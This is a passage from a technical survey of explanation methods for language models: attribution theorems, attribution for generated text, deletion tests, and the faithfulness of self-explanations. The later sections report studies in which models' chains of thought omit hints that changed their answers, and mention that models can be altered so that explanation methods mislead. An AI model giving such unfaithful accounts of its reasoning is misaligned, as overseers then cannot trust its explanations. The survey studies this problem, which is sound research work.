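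Han and colleagues turn this into what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any allowed $g$ can achieve over all inputs. In simplified notation,

$$d = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \, \ell(f, g, x).$$

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. This is because the explanation is one of the allowed functions, so its worst error over all inputs is at least $d$, and any neighbourhood containing the input with that error will do. If the model is itself a weighted sum, $d$ is zero and the theorem sets no limit on the explanation's accuracy.

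This result is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may be far from $x_0$ and contain only inputs that nobody cares about. In practice, it means people should decide which changes to the input interest them before choosing a method. In Han and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the test replaced features with zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise. Ju and colleagues found the same kind of match between method and test for text. Deleting words corresponds to the last three rows of the table. Replacing a word with any of thousands of others is a different kind of change, which none of the eight methods covers in general.

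### What disagreement is evidence of

Disagreement between two methods doesn't show that one of them is wrong unless they are supposed to compute the same thing, as Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are, or someone uses both to settle the same question. Neely and colleagues add that many rankings of word importance may be equally faithful, since each captures only a small part of what the model does.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts an image experiment in which most of the methods drew similar-looking heat maps of a handwritten zero for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels. Several such methods could agree with each other simply because they all trace the outline of the digit. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to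 adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This reduces the conflict users see, but it changes the model, and methods that agree on the new model can still all be wrong about it.

### Same score, different behaviour

Even a carefully chosen method may produce scores that don't help answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers questions about how the output changes when one feature changes by at most some amount $\delta$. For example, an auditor may want to know whether the output changes at all, and a rejected loan applicant may want to know in which direction it changes.

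Their main theorem concerns methods with two properties. Let $\Phi_j(f, \mu, x)$ be the score of feature $j$, where the baseline $\mu$ is a distribution of reference inputs. One property is completeness. As in the identity for Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, which is now the average $\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$. The other is linearity. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone:

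$$\Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j)$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. With a single feature, completeness already fixes the score. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, the score has to be $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the method does internally. Here are five small models:

| Model $f(x)$ | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | Score | Effect of a small increase from $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
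| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| $\min(3x, 2 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| $1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| $(2x - 1)^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

A score of 1 is compatible with a rise, a fall or no change, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers did take Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

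The general proof uses the same idea. Bilodeau and colleagues build a model in which the features contribute separately, so linearity reduces the problem to one feature. They give the model any behaviour they like within $\delta$ of the input, then change its behaviour farther away to produce any score they want. Therefore, for any two local behaviours, there are two models, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that have those behaviours but the same score $\phi$.

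Now suppose that a user sees only the score and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that the user decides on the behaviour of $f_1$. The user is then right about $f_0$ with probability $1 - h(\phi)$ and right about $f_1$ with probability $h(\phi)$. These add up to 1, which is also what a coin toss achieves. In statistical terms,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

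where each term is the user's success rate on the least favourable model with one of the two behaviours.

The proof requires a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood and a class of models rich enough to contain these bent functions, such as neural networks of moderate size. But the result concerns the worst case, and ordinary training might seldom produce such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove that, for a family of simple random polynomials, the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time.

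They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. The experiments didn't include text.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can try the changes themselves. To find out whether a feature matters, Bilodeau and colleagues pick $n$ random values for it within a range of width $\delta$ and see whether the output ever moves. This never raises a false alarm. It can miss a change, but not easily if the output can't change faster than some rate $L$. An output that moves by $\varepsilon$ at one point must then also differ from its original value for a distance of $\varepsilon / L$ on either side. The chance of detecting the change is

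$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

provided the point isn't near the edge of the range. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries detect it 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries are enough for a detection rate above 90%. The limit on $L$ doesn't rescue SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because their theorem also holds for models with such a limit.

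For text, testing an edit directly often takes less computation than using an attribution method. One extra run of the model shows whether its prediction changes when "dislike" replaces "hate", though the result applies only to that edit.

### Which models and questions escape the theorems

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they don't depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly shows whether a sufficiently small change matters. But in their proof, how small the change must be depends on the model, and no single size works for every differentiable function. Someone who knows only the gradient therefore can't tell how large a change it is reliable for.

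*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) develops this objection into a more general theory. The theory starts with the set of models that the user considers possible and that give the observed output at $x_0$. The explanation narrows this set to the models that would get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce fewer combinations of predictions on a random sample of other inputs than the original set could. If they can still produce all the same combinations, the user has learned nothing certain about how the model behaves on other inputs.

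By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its steepness, because a function's slope at $x_0$ can change without affecting its values more than a tiny distance away. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. In the example $x - 5x^2$, the slope changes at a rate of 10. A user who knew that the slope could change no faster than this could infer from a slope of 1 at zero that the output keeps rising until at least $x = 0.1$.

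SHAP is likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a known maximum depth. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't help. They also hold even when everyone is honest, although people can alter models so that gradients, LIME or SHAP give misleading explanations. Günther and colleagues suggest giving users some information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation.

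Günther and colleagues count an explanation as uninformative unless it rules something out with certainty, and they leave merely probable conclusions to future work. But a developer who has seen a method find planted clues in similar models has some reason to expect it to work again. An explanation can also count as informative while ruling out very little, and they stress that being informative isn't enough to make it useful.

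Bilodeau and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave text and language models open. Their theorem assumes continuous features, so it applies directly to small changes in a word's embedding, but readers of a heat map usually want to know what would happen without the word. If the baseline is the text with its words deleted and the words contribute independently, SHAP gives exactly the effect of deleting each word. Each word is either present or absent, so the function's behavior between those two states doesn't matter. SHAP can still mislead when words interact, as "superb" and "moving" did.

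Predicting the effect of replacing a word is riskier, because a position in a sentence can hold any word in the vocabulary, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to apply to features with more than a few distinct values. If SHAP scores "hate" by averaging over random replacements, the score may not show whether the model's verdict would have changed if the reviewer had written "dislike".

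## What an attribution score means when the model writes text

Researchers designed most attribution methods for classifiers, which read a text and output one label. It is then clear which output a heat map should explain and which words can receive credit. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

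$$p(y_1 \mid x)\; \times\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; \times\; \cdots\; \times\; p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Each next-token prediction is a classification over the vocabulary, so the usual attribution methods can explain it. But whoever applies them has to decide which predictions to explain and whether to assign scores to words the model has already generated.

### Five choices

*The Attribution Contract* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and writes "Le chien est noir." Integrated Gradients explains "noir" differently depending on which tokens can receive credit. If every earlier token can, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If only the prompt can, most of it goes to "black". The French words are still in the model's input, but they keep their real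 values all along the path from the baseline, so their scores are zero.

Both heat maps come from the same model, sentence and method, and each is a reasonable answer to a different question. Nguyen therefore wants anyone who reports an attribution score to state five things, which together make up an Attribution Contract:

| Part of the contract | What helped predict "noir"? | Which part of the prompt accounts for "noir"? | Which part of the prompt accounts for the whole sentence? |
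|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of the sentence |
| What stays fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | The French sentence |
| Output to explain | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Generation process | Left to right | Left to right | Left to right |
| What can receive credit | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Prompt | Prompt |

Some models don't write from left to right, so the generation process can also need explaining. A model that fills in masked positions might first put "city" after "The capital of France is" and later change it to "Paris". One can then ask which stage produced "Paris", a question that doesn't apply to a classifier.

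### Reading the wrong question into a heat map

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, using Integrated Gradients and 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The answers were at most 16 tokens long. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat's formatting tokens, especially the marker that begins the text.

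A lower attribution score for the question doesn't show that it mattered less than the model's own words, since the model wrote those words in response to the question. Nguyen calls this mistaken inference the self-attribution fallacy and describes how it could mislead a developer. Suppose a model summarises a document and mentions a name that isn't in it. The developer runs Integrated Gradients on the name and finds most of the credit on the preceding words of the summary and little on the document. The document could still have contributed to the error, because the heat map shows only what helped to predict the next token. To find out which parts of the document account for the name, the developer has to hold the summary fixed up to that point and let only the document receive credit.

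When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and recomputed the scores, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed, so hiding the generated tokens in the existing heat map isn't enough. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same.

The choice of score matters about as much. Nguyen explained the same tokens using the raw score, the probability and the log-probability, and the rank correlations between the results were only 0.47 to 0.62. This is surprising for the last two, because

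$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e_i} = p \cdot \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial e_i},$$

so at any single point their gradients are proportional and rank the tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which $p$ changes, so the two versions give different weight to different parts of the path.

### When the scores don't add up

Integrated Gradients guarantees that its scores sum to the change in output, a property called completeness. This guarantee also failed on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many small networks. As the input moves along the path from the baseline, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump.

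A small invented example shows the problem. Suppose that moving an input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 3. The output rises with a slope of 1, except for a jump of 2 halfway, when the router switches experts. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients accounts for only 1 of the 3 points, however many steps it takes. If we make the model use the final expert throughout, the output goes from 2 to 3 and the scores add up to the full change. But this change is smaller because it leaves out the effect of switching experts.

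On 60 of the questions, the sum of the scores differed from the actual change by a median of 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the choice of experts frozen, this median gap fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200, so most of the error came from the routing.

The second model in the study is Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, where Nguyen works. Its gap mostly shrank as the number of steps grew. Nguyen suggests this is because the order in which Steerling fills in tokens stays fixed along the path, but acknowledges that the two models also differ in architecture, size and training data. The result for frozen experts is better evidence because it compares OLMoE with itself.

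Scores that fail completeness can still do well on a deletion test. On OLMoE, deleting tokens in the order given by Integrated Gradients beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens that Nguyen examined, and adding them back in that order did so for 78%. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with how well the ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22). Beating a random order is an easy test, so Nguyen's claim that the deletion test shows such rankings to be correct is too strong.

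Because Integrated Gradients is not complete on OLMoE, it also falls outside the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which covers only complete and linear methods. That doesn't make the method informative.

### Influence that passes through generated words

Holding the generated text fixed understates the prompt's influence when the model works in steps. The last line of a solution to a maths problem may depend mainly on an intermediate result that the model wrote, which in turn depends on the numbers in the prompt. If we count only the prompt's direct effect on the last line, we miss most of its influence.

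Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this influence with a method called CAGE. They use an existing attribution method to score each generated sentence against everything before it. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence sum to one. With $A$ for the resulting table, the total influence is

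$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ is the direct influence, $A^2$ is the influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum ends because a sentence can influence only later sentences.

Suppose an intermediate sentence gets 0.8 of its credit from prompt sentence P and 0.2 from prompt sentence Q. The final sentence gets 0.1 from P, 0.3 from Q and 0.6 from the intermediate sentence (again, invented numbers). Judging by direct influence, Q matters three times as much as P. With the indirect influence included, P comes out ahead:

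$$\text{P: } 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58, \qquad \text{Q: } 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42.$$

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to list some of the facts in the prompt, another was to solve maths problems, and a third was to answer questions that require combining several facts (MorehopQA). In the deletion test, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. These are some of the results for Qwen 3 8B, where lower is better:

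| Underlying method | MorehopQA: direct | MorehopQA: CAGE | Facts: direct | Facts: CAGE | Maths: direct | Maths: CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.210 | 0.202 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.207 | 0.159 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

CAGE improved the average score in all 120 comparisons across models, tasks, methods and two versions of the test. The average gain was between 11% and 16%, depending on the set of tests. The paper's headline figure of 40% comes from a different measure, which checks whether the attribution is spread roughly evenly over the sentences of a maths problem and avoids irrelevant sentences. That measure assumes the model relies about equally on every sentence of the original problem.

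Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction, not "a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation". The difference matters in one of their examples, where a model that had to list three facts wrote down the second, third and fifth facts from its prompt. CAGE's explanation of the last two lines also credited the second fact, which appears only in the first line of the output. Walker and Ewetz take this to mean that the model kept track of what it had already listed. It may have, but CAGE credits the second fact whenever the later lines have any positive score for the first line, whatever the reason.

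Multiplying scores along a path can also give credit to the wrong source. Suppose an intermediate sentence takes a name from P and a number from Q, and the final answer uses only the number. CAGE still passes credit back to P, because a score for a whole sentence doesn't record which part of it the answer used.

Long reasoning makes the original problem worse. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3 8B a task that required finding several items in a long text. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, the input's share of the attribution fell from 19% to 7%. The ranking within the input also became less accurate, as the share of tokens known to matter that appeared in the top tenth of input tokens fell from 26% to 9%. Like CAGE, their method traces influence back through the reasoning, but it does so token by token. They criticise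 CAGE for working with whole sentences and for the amount of computation it needs.

The same problem arises in conversations with many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's AI agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance eligibility. Tracing back turn by turn leads to the customer's health-related reason for cancelling. Across four models, this kind of tracing raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

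However, Tang and colleagues count a source as correct if it appears in a map of the conversation that language models drew up and people partly checked. Some of the conversations came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model whose internals are not public, so the researchers used smaller open models to trace them. This method can show where the information in a claim came from, which helps someone checking a refund, but it can't show how GPT-4.1 arrived at the claim.

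### Deletion tests for models that write

Deletion tests need some adjustment as well. One kind treats each attribution score as a probability instead of deleting words according to a cut-off. If a word has a score of 0.8, the test keeps it 80% of the time and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can do well on the sufficiency version of this test by giving every word a high score. (Decoder-only models, the kind behind most chatbots, predict each token from the ones before it.) On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and got 0.089 (higher is better in this version).

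Huang and Chan's solution is to raise every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, if three words have scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, and each score is the probability of keeping that word, 1.1 words are kept on average. Raising the scores to the power $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which raises the average to 1.6 words and leaves the ranking unchanged. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

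With this correction, random scores no longer do well on sufficiency, but the attribution methods beat them only when the test keeps more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the top words badly. On comprehensiveness, random scores remain hard to beat. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores averaged 0.377, compared with 0.366 for Integrated Gradients, 0.416 for attention weights and 0.420 for Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM.

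Even when the number of words kept is the same, results can depend on how the others are removed. Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed embeddings are still unlike normal text. *ICE* (2026) compares ways of removing tokens in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and finds that results differ by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English tests that used deletion, the explanations did worse than random ones.

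### A precise question can have several answers

An Attribution Contract specifies what a score is meant to measure. It doesn't show that the score is correct, or even that there is only one correct score. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines what its scores are meant to measure. It keeps the model's response fixed, replaces chosen prompt tokens with end-of-text markers, and measures the change in the response's log-probability. It then divides this change among the tokens, giving positive scores to those that supported the response and negative scores to those that opposed it.

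The scores add up to the measured change by construction, but each token's share depends on a rule that Liang and colleagues chose. When the model multiplies two quantities that both change, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. In attention, for example, the weights and the vectors they average both change. Giving the whole joint effect to the weights would produce the same total but different token scores. Liang and colleagues report that their method gets better deletion scores than Pan and colleagues' method on most tasks. This supports using the rule to rank tokens for deletion, but it doesn't make the rule the only correct way to divide the change.

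*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about a model's written reasoning: how the model's internal representation of one step affects a later step, how a step changes the range of continuations the model might write, and how removing a step changes the probability of the particular text it did write. The paper's method addresses only the third question, and the paper explicitly leaves the first aside. *ICE* likewise tests only whether the highlighted tokens affect the output, and notes that testing faithfulness to the mechanism would require examining the model's internal representations.

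## Explanations that language models write about themselves

Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, even without access to the model's weights, and it will usually write a fluent reply. Unlike a heat map, this self-explanation can mention a rule or fact that isn't in the prompt. How much it could reveal about the model's computation depends partly on whether the model writes it before or after the answer.

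An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. When writing the explanation, the model may use the internal values that led to the answer, because a transformer can still attend to earlier positions. But as with any system that predicts before it explains, nothing requires the model to use those values, and it may instead write the explanation a person would give.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so writing it can be part of computing the answer. For example, a model multiplying 47 by 86 might first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add those two numbers from its own text to get 4,042. But the question is still in the input, so the model can also answer without using what it wrote. It could reach an answer while processing the question and then write reasoning that leads to it.

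### Words and hints that the explanation leaves out

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) searched for words that change a model's answer when inserted into the input, then checked whether the model's explanation mentions them. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model judged that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which makes sense because the man's suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

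The models were versions of T5-base, a small language model by today's standards, trained on human-written explanations. A second T5 suggested insertions, and the researchers also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The table shows, for each dataset, the model with the most unfaithful explanations:

| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the answer | Of these, explanation omits the inserted words | Share of all items |
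|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense?) | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |

These figures come from a search for failures, so they don't mean that 59% of a model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by making the model focus on some other part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare, but they didn't test it. They checked 800 explanations by hand for paraphrases of the inserted words and found none.

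Writing the explanation before the answer didn't help. In the design that reached 59.0% on CoS-E, one model writes an explanation and a second model predicts the answer from both the question and the explanation, so the second model can use the inserted word in the question even if the explanation leaves it out.

In another test, Atanasova and colleagues turned explanations into new inputs. One explanation was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." They gave the model "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair of sentences, and it classified the second as following from the first. The new answer conflicted with the original answer for 8 to 10% of all e-SNLI items and 23 to 40% of all ComVE items, although the researchers could build new inputs for fewer than half of the e-SNLI items.

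Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to chains of thought by planting a reason in the prompt. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) explains that the prompt might suggest an answer, contain worked examples whose answer is always (A), or invite the model to rely on a stereotype. The paper gives the example of whether 3! equals 3 or 6. Without a hint, the model multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 and picks 6. If the prompt suggests 3, the model may write "3! = 3" and pick 3. The chain of thought counts as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the chain doesn't mention it. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found that such hints shifted the answers significantly while the reasoning did not mention them.

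Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in proprietary reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. The faithfulness rate was 81.0% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, 73.1% for MiniMax-M2.5, 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and 56.9% for OLMo-3-7B-Think. *Lie to Me* concludes that training matters more than size, since MiniMax-M2.5 has 230 billion parameters but scored only slightly higher than Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion. The two OLMo models are evidence against this, because the larger one did much better.

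An explanation that fails to mention a hint is incomplete, but its written steps may still have influenced the answer. In the example, the hint may have led the model to write "3! = 3", and that line may then have produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Parcalabescu and Frank add that we shouldn't expect a model to mention something it doesn't recognise as an influence. Both points are fair, but they don't help a reader who wants to know why the model chose 3, because the explanation still leaves out the hint, which is the most important part of the reason.

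### Asking the model to test its own explanation

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ask models for explanations that make a checkable prediction. In one example, Llama 2 rejected an applicant with a biology degree for a senior software job. The researchers asked it to change at most five words of the résumé so that the answer would be yes, and it replaced the degree with one in computer science. They then submitted the edited résumé in a new session, so that the earlier request couldn't influence the result, and the model answered yes, which matched the prediction.

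They also asked models to list the words needed for an answer, or to black out those words in the text. If the explanation is faithful, the model should be unable to answer without them. In the classification prompt, they told the model that the text might contain redactions and that it could answer "unknown". This method makes the deletion test usable on chatbots whose probabilities are unavailable, though it assumes that the model can interpret redactions correctly.

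The results varied by model, task and type of explanation. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, edits passed consistently only on film reviews, while lists of important words did well only on simple artificial stories and on judging whether one text follows from another. For film reviews, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral was far better than the other models at listing important words, and Falcon 40B was best at blacking them out. Changing the wording of the prompts made little difference for Llama 2. These models date from 2023, so the rankings are weak evidence about current ones, but Madsen and colleagues' advice not to trust self-explanations in general doesn't depend on the rankings.

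A model may fail the check only because it needed a different prompt, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. If it passes, its explanation may still be incomplete. In the résumé test, a computer science degree was enough to change the answer, but more work experience might have changed it as well, and the applicant wouldn't learn that from the explanation. A model could also pass without any information about its own computation, if it evaluates résumés roughly as people do and can guess which edit would persuade a person. Madsen and colleagues accept this possibility and would still call such explanations faithful.

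### Consistent outputs are not enough

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure self-consistency (whether a model's outputs fit together) rather than faithfulness, because none of them examines how the network produced the answer or the explanation. A network could use different parameters for answering and explaining and still give outputs that match. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

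Two sorting programs can produce the same output by different processes. Similarly, an explanation can correctly predict a model's answers without describing how the model computes them, so passing a test is much weaker evidence about an explanation than failing one. If changing a word changes the answer and the explanation omits that word, we can tell that the explanation is incomplete even if we know nothing about the network.

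Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the verdicts differed widely. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, computes Shapley values for the input tokens twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and compares the two lists. Suppose three words have contributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation (invented numbers). The cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions, is

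$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.6}{0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.21}{0.46} \approx 0.46.$$

CC-SHAP doesn't need specially edited inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank describe it as a small step towards measuring faithfulness, but still a measure of consistency. It inherits the problems of Shapley values and can penalise a correct explanation. For example, if a model ignored a film's plot and its explanation says that the plot made no difference, the word "plot" matters to the explanation but not to the answer.

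### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

Chan and colleagues tested metrics for diagnosticity, the share of explanation pairs in which a metric rates the more faithful one higher. They used random scores as the unfaithful explanation in each pair. That doesn't work for explanations written as sentences, because a random string of words isn't believable. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead edit the information stored in the model.

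One test question asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. One copy of the model works with the usual facts, while the researchers make the other treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as a piece of furniture. Both copies should answer 2, but a correct explanation of the first copy's answer counts the grape and the kiwifruit, while a correct explanation of the second's counts the countertop and the kiwifruit.

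Call the copies $A$ and $B$, and let $\varepsilon_i^A$ and $\varepsilon_i^B$ be the explanations that fit them for question $i$. If $F_A$ is the faithfulness score that a metric gives an explanation of copy $A$, its diagnosticity over $n$ questions is

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[F_A(\varepsilon_i^A) > F_A(\varepsilon_i^B)\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

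Zaman and Srivastava used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main experiments, they edited the models by stating the new facts in the prompt. The tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. They composed the explanations separately instead of letting the edited models write them, so that each explanation would reflect the difference between the copies.

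Four of the metrics come from Lanham and colleagues (2023), who damage a chain of thought and watch the answer:

- **Early answering** cuts the chain off before the end.
- **Filler tokens** replaces it with dots.
- **Adding mistakes** inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the beginning and lets the model continue.

A model that relies on its reasoning should change its answer in the first three tests and keep it under paraphrasing. Zaman and Srivastava measured the change in the answer's probability. They also tested CC-SHAP, a version of the inserted-word test with random words, and simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer. The table gives the diagnosticity scores, with Qwen's first in each cell and Gemma's second:

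| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation after the answer* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Inserted words | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| *Chain of thought* | | | | |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
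| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No metric was significantly better than 0.50, the paper's random baseline, across all tasks and models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight measurements, but significantly so in only five. The filler-token test scored 0.824 for Qwen on facts, but for Gemma on the same task it scored the wrong explanation higher most of the time. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that early answering has the same problem as deletion tests, since a chain that breaks off mid-sentence is an unusual input. On the multi-step questions, no metric significantly beat the baseline,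 though with only 200 questions a small advantage would be hard to detect.

The scores near zero partly reflect how the formula treats ties. Simulatability and the inserted-word test give coarse results, such as yes or no, so the right and wrong explanations often get the same result. The formula counts every tie as a failure because it requires the right explanation to score strictly higher. A yes/no metric that tossed a fair coin for each explanation would score 0.25, the chance of getting "yes" for the right one and "no" for the wrong one, so a baseline of 0.50 is too high for these metrics.

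Zaman and Srivastava found that early answering scored 0.030 for Qwen on facts when they recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.752 when they used the change in probability. The first version nearly always gives two explanations the same score, so it is useless for choosing between them, but that doesn't mean it ranks the wrong one higher 97% of the time. They recommend graded scores, which is probably the experiment's most useful practical result.

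The reliability of the pairs also depends on how well the edits worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the correct explanation was more probable under the edited model than the other one. It nearly always was for facts, but less than half the time for analogies. They attribute the analogy result to conflicts with widely known facts, because those edits changed the capitals of countries. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores, 0.939 and 0.318, both come from the analogy task, where the supposedly faithful explanation may not have been faithful. Even when the check succeeds, it shows only that the model has absorbed the new fact, not that the fact produced the answer.

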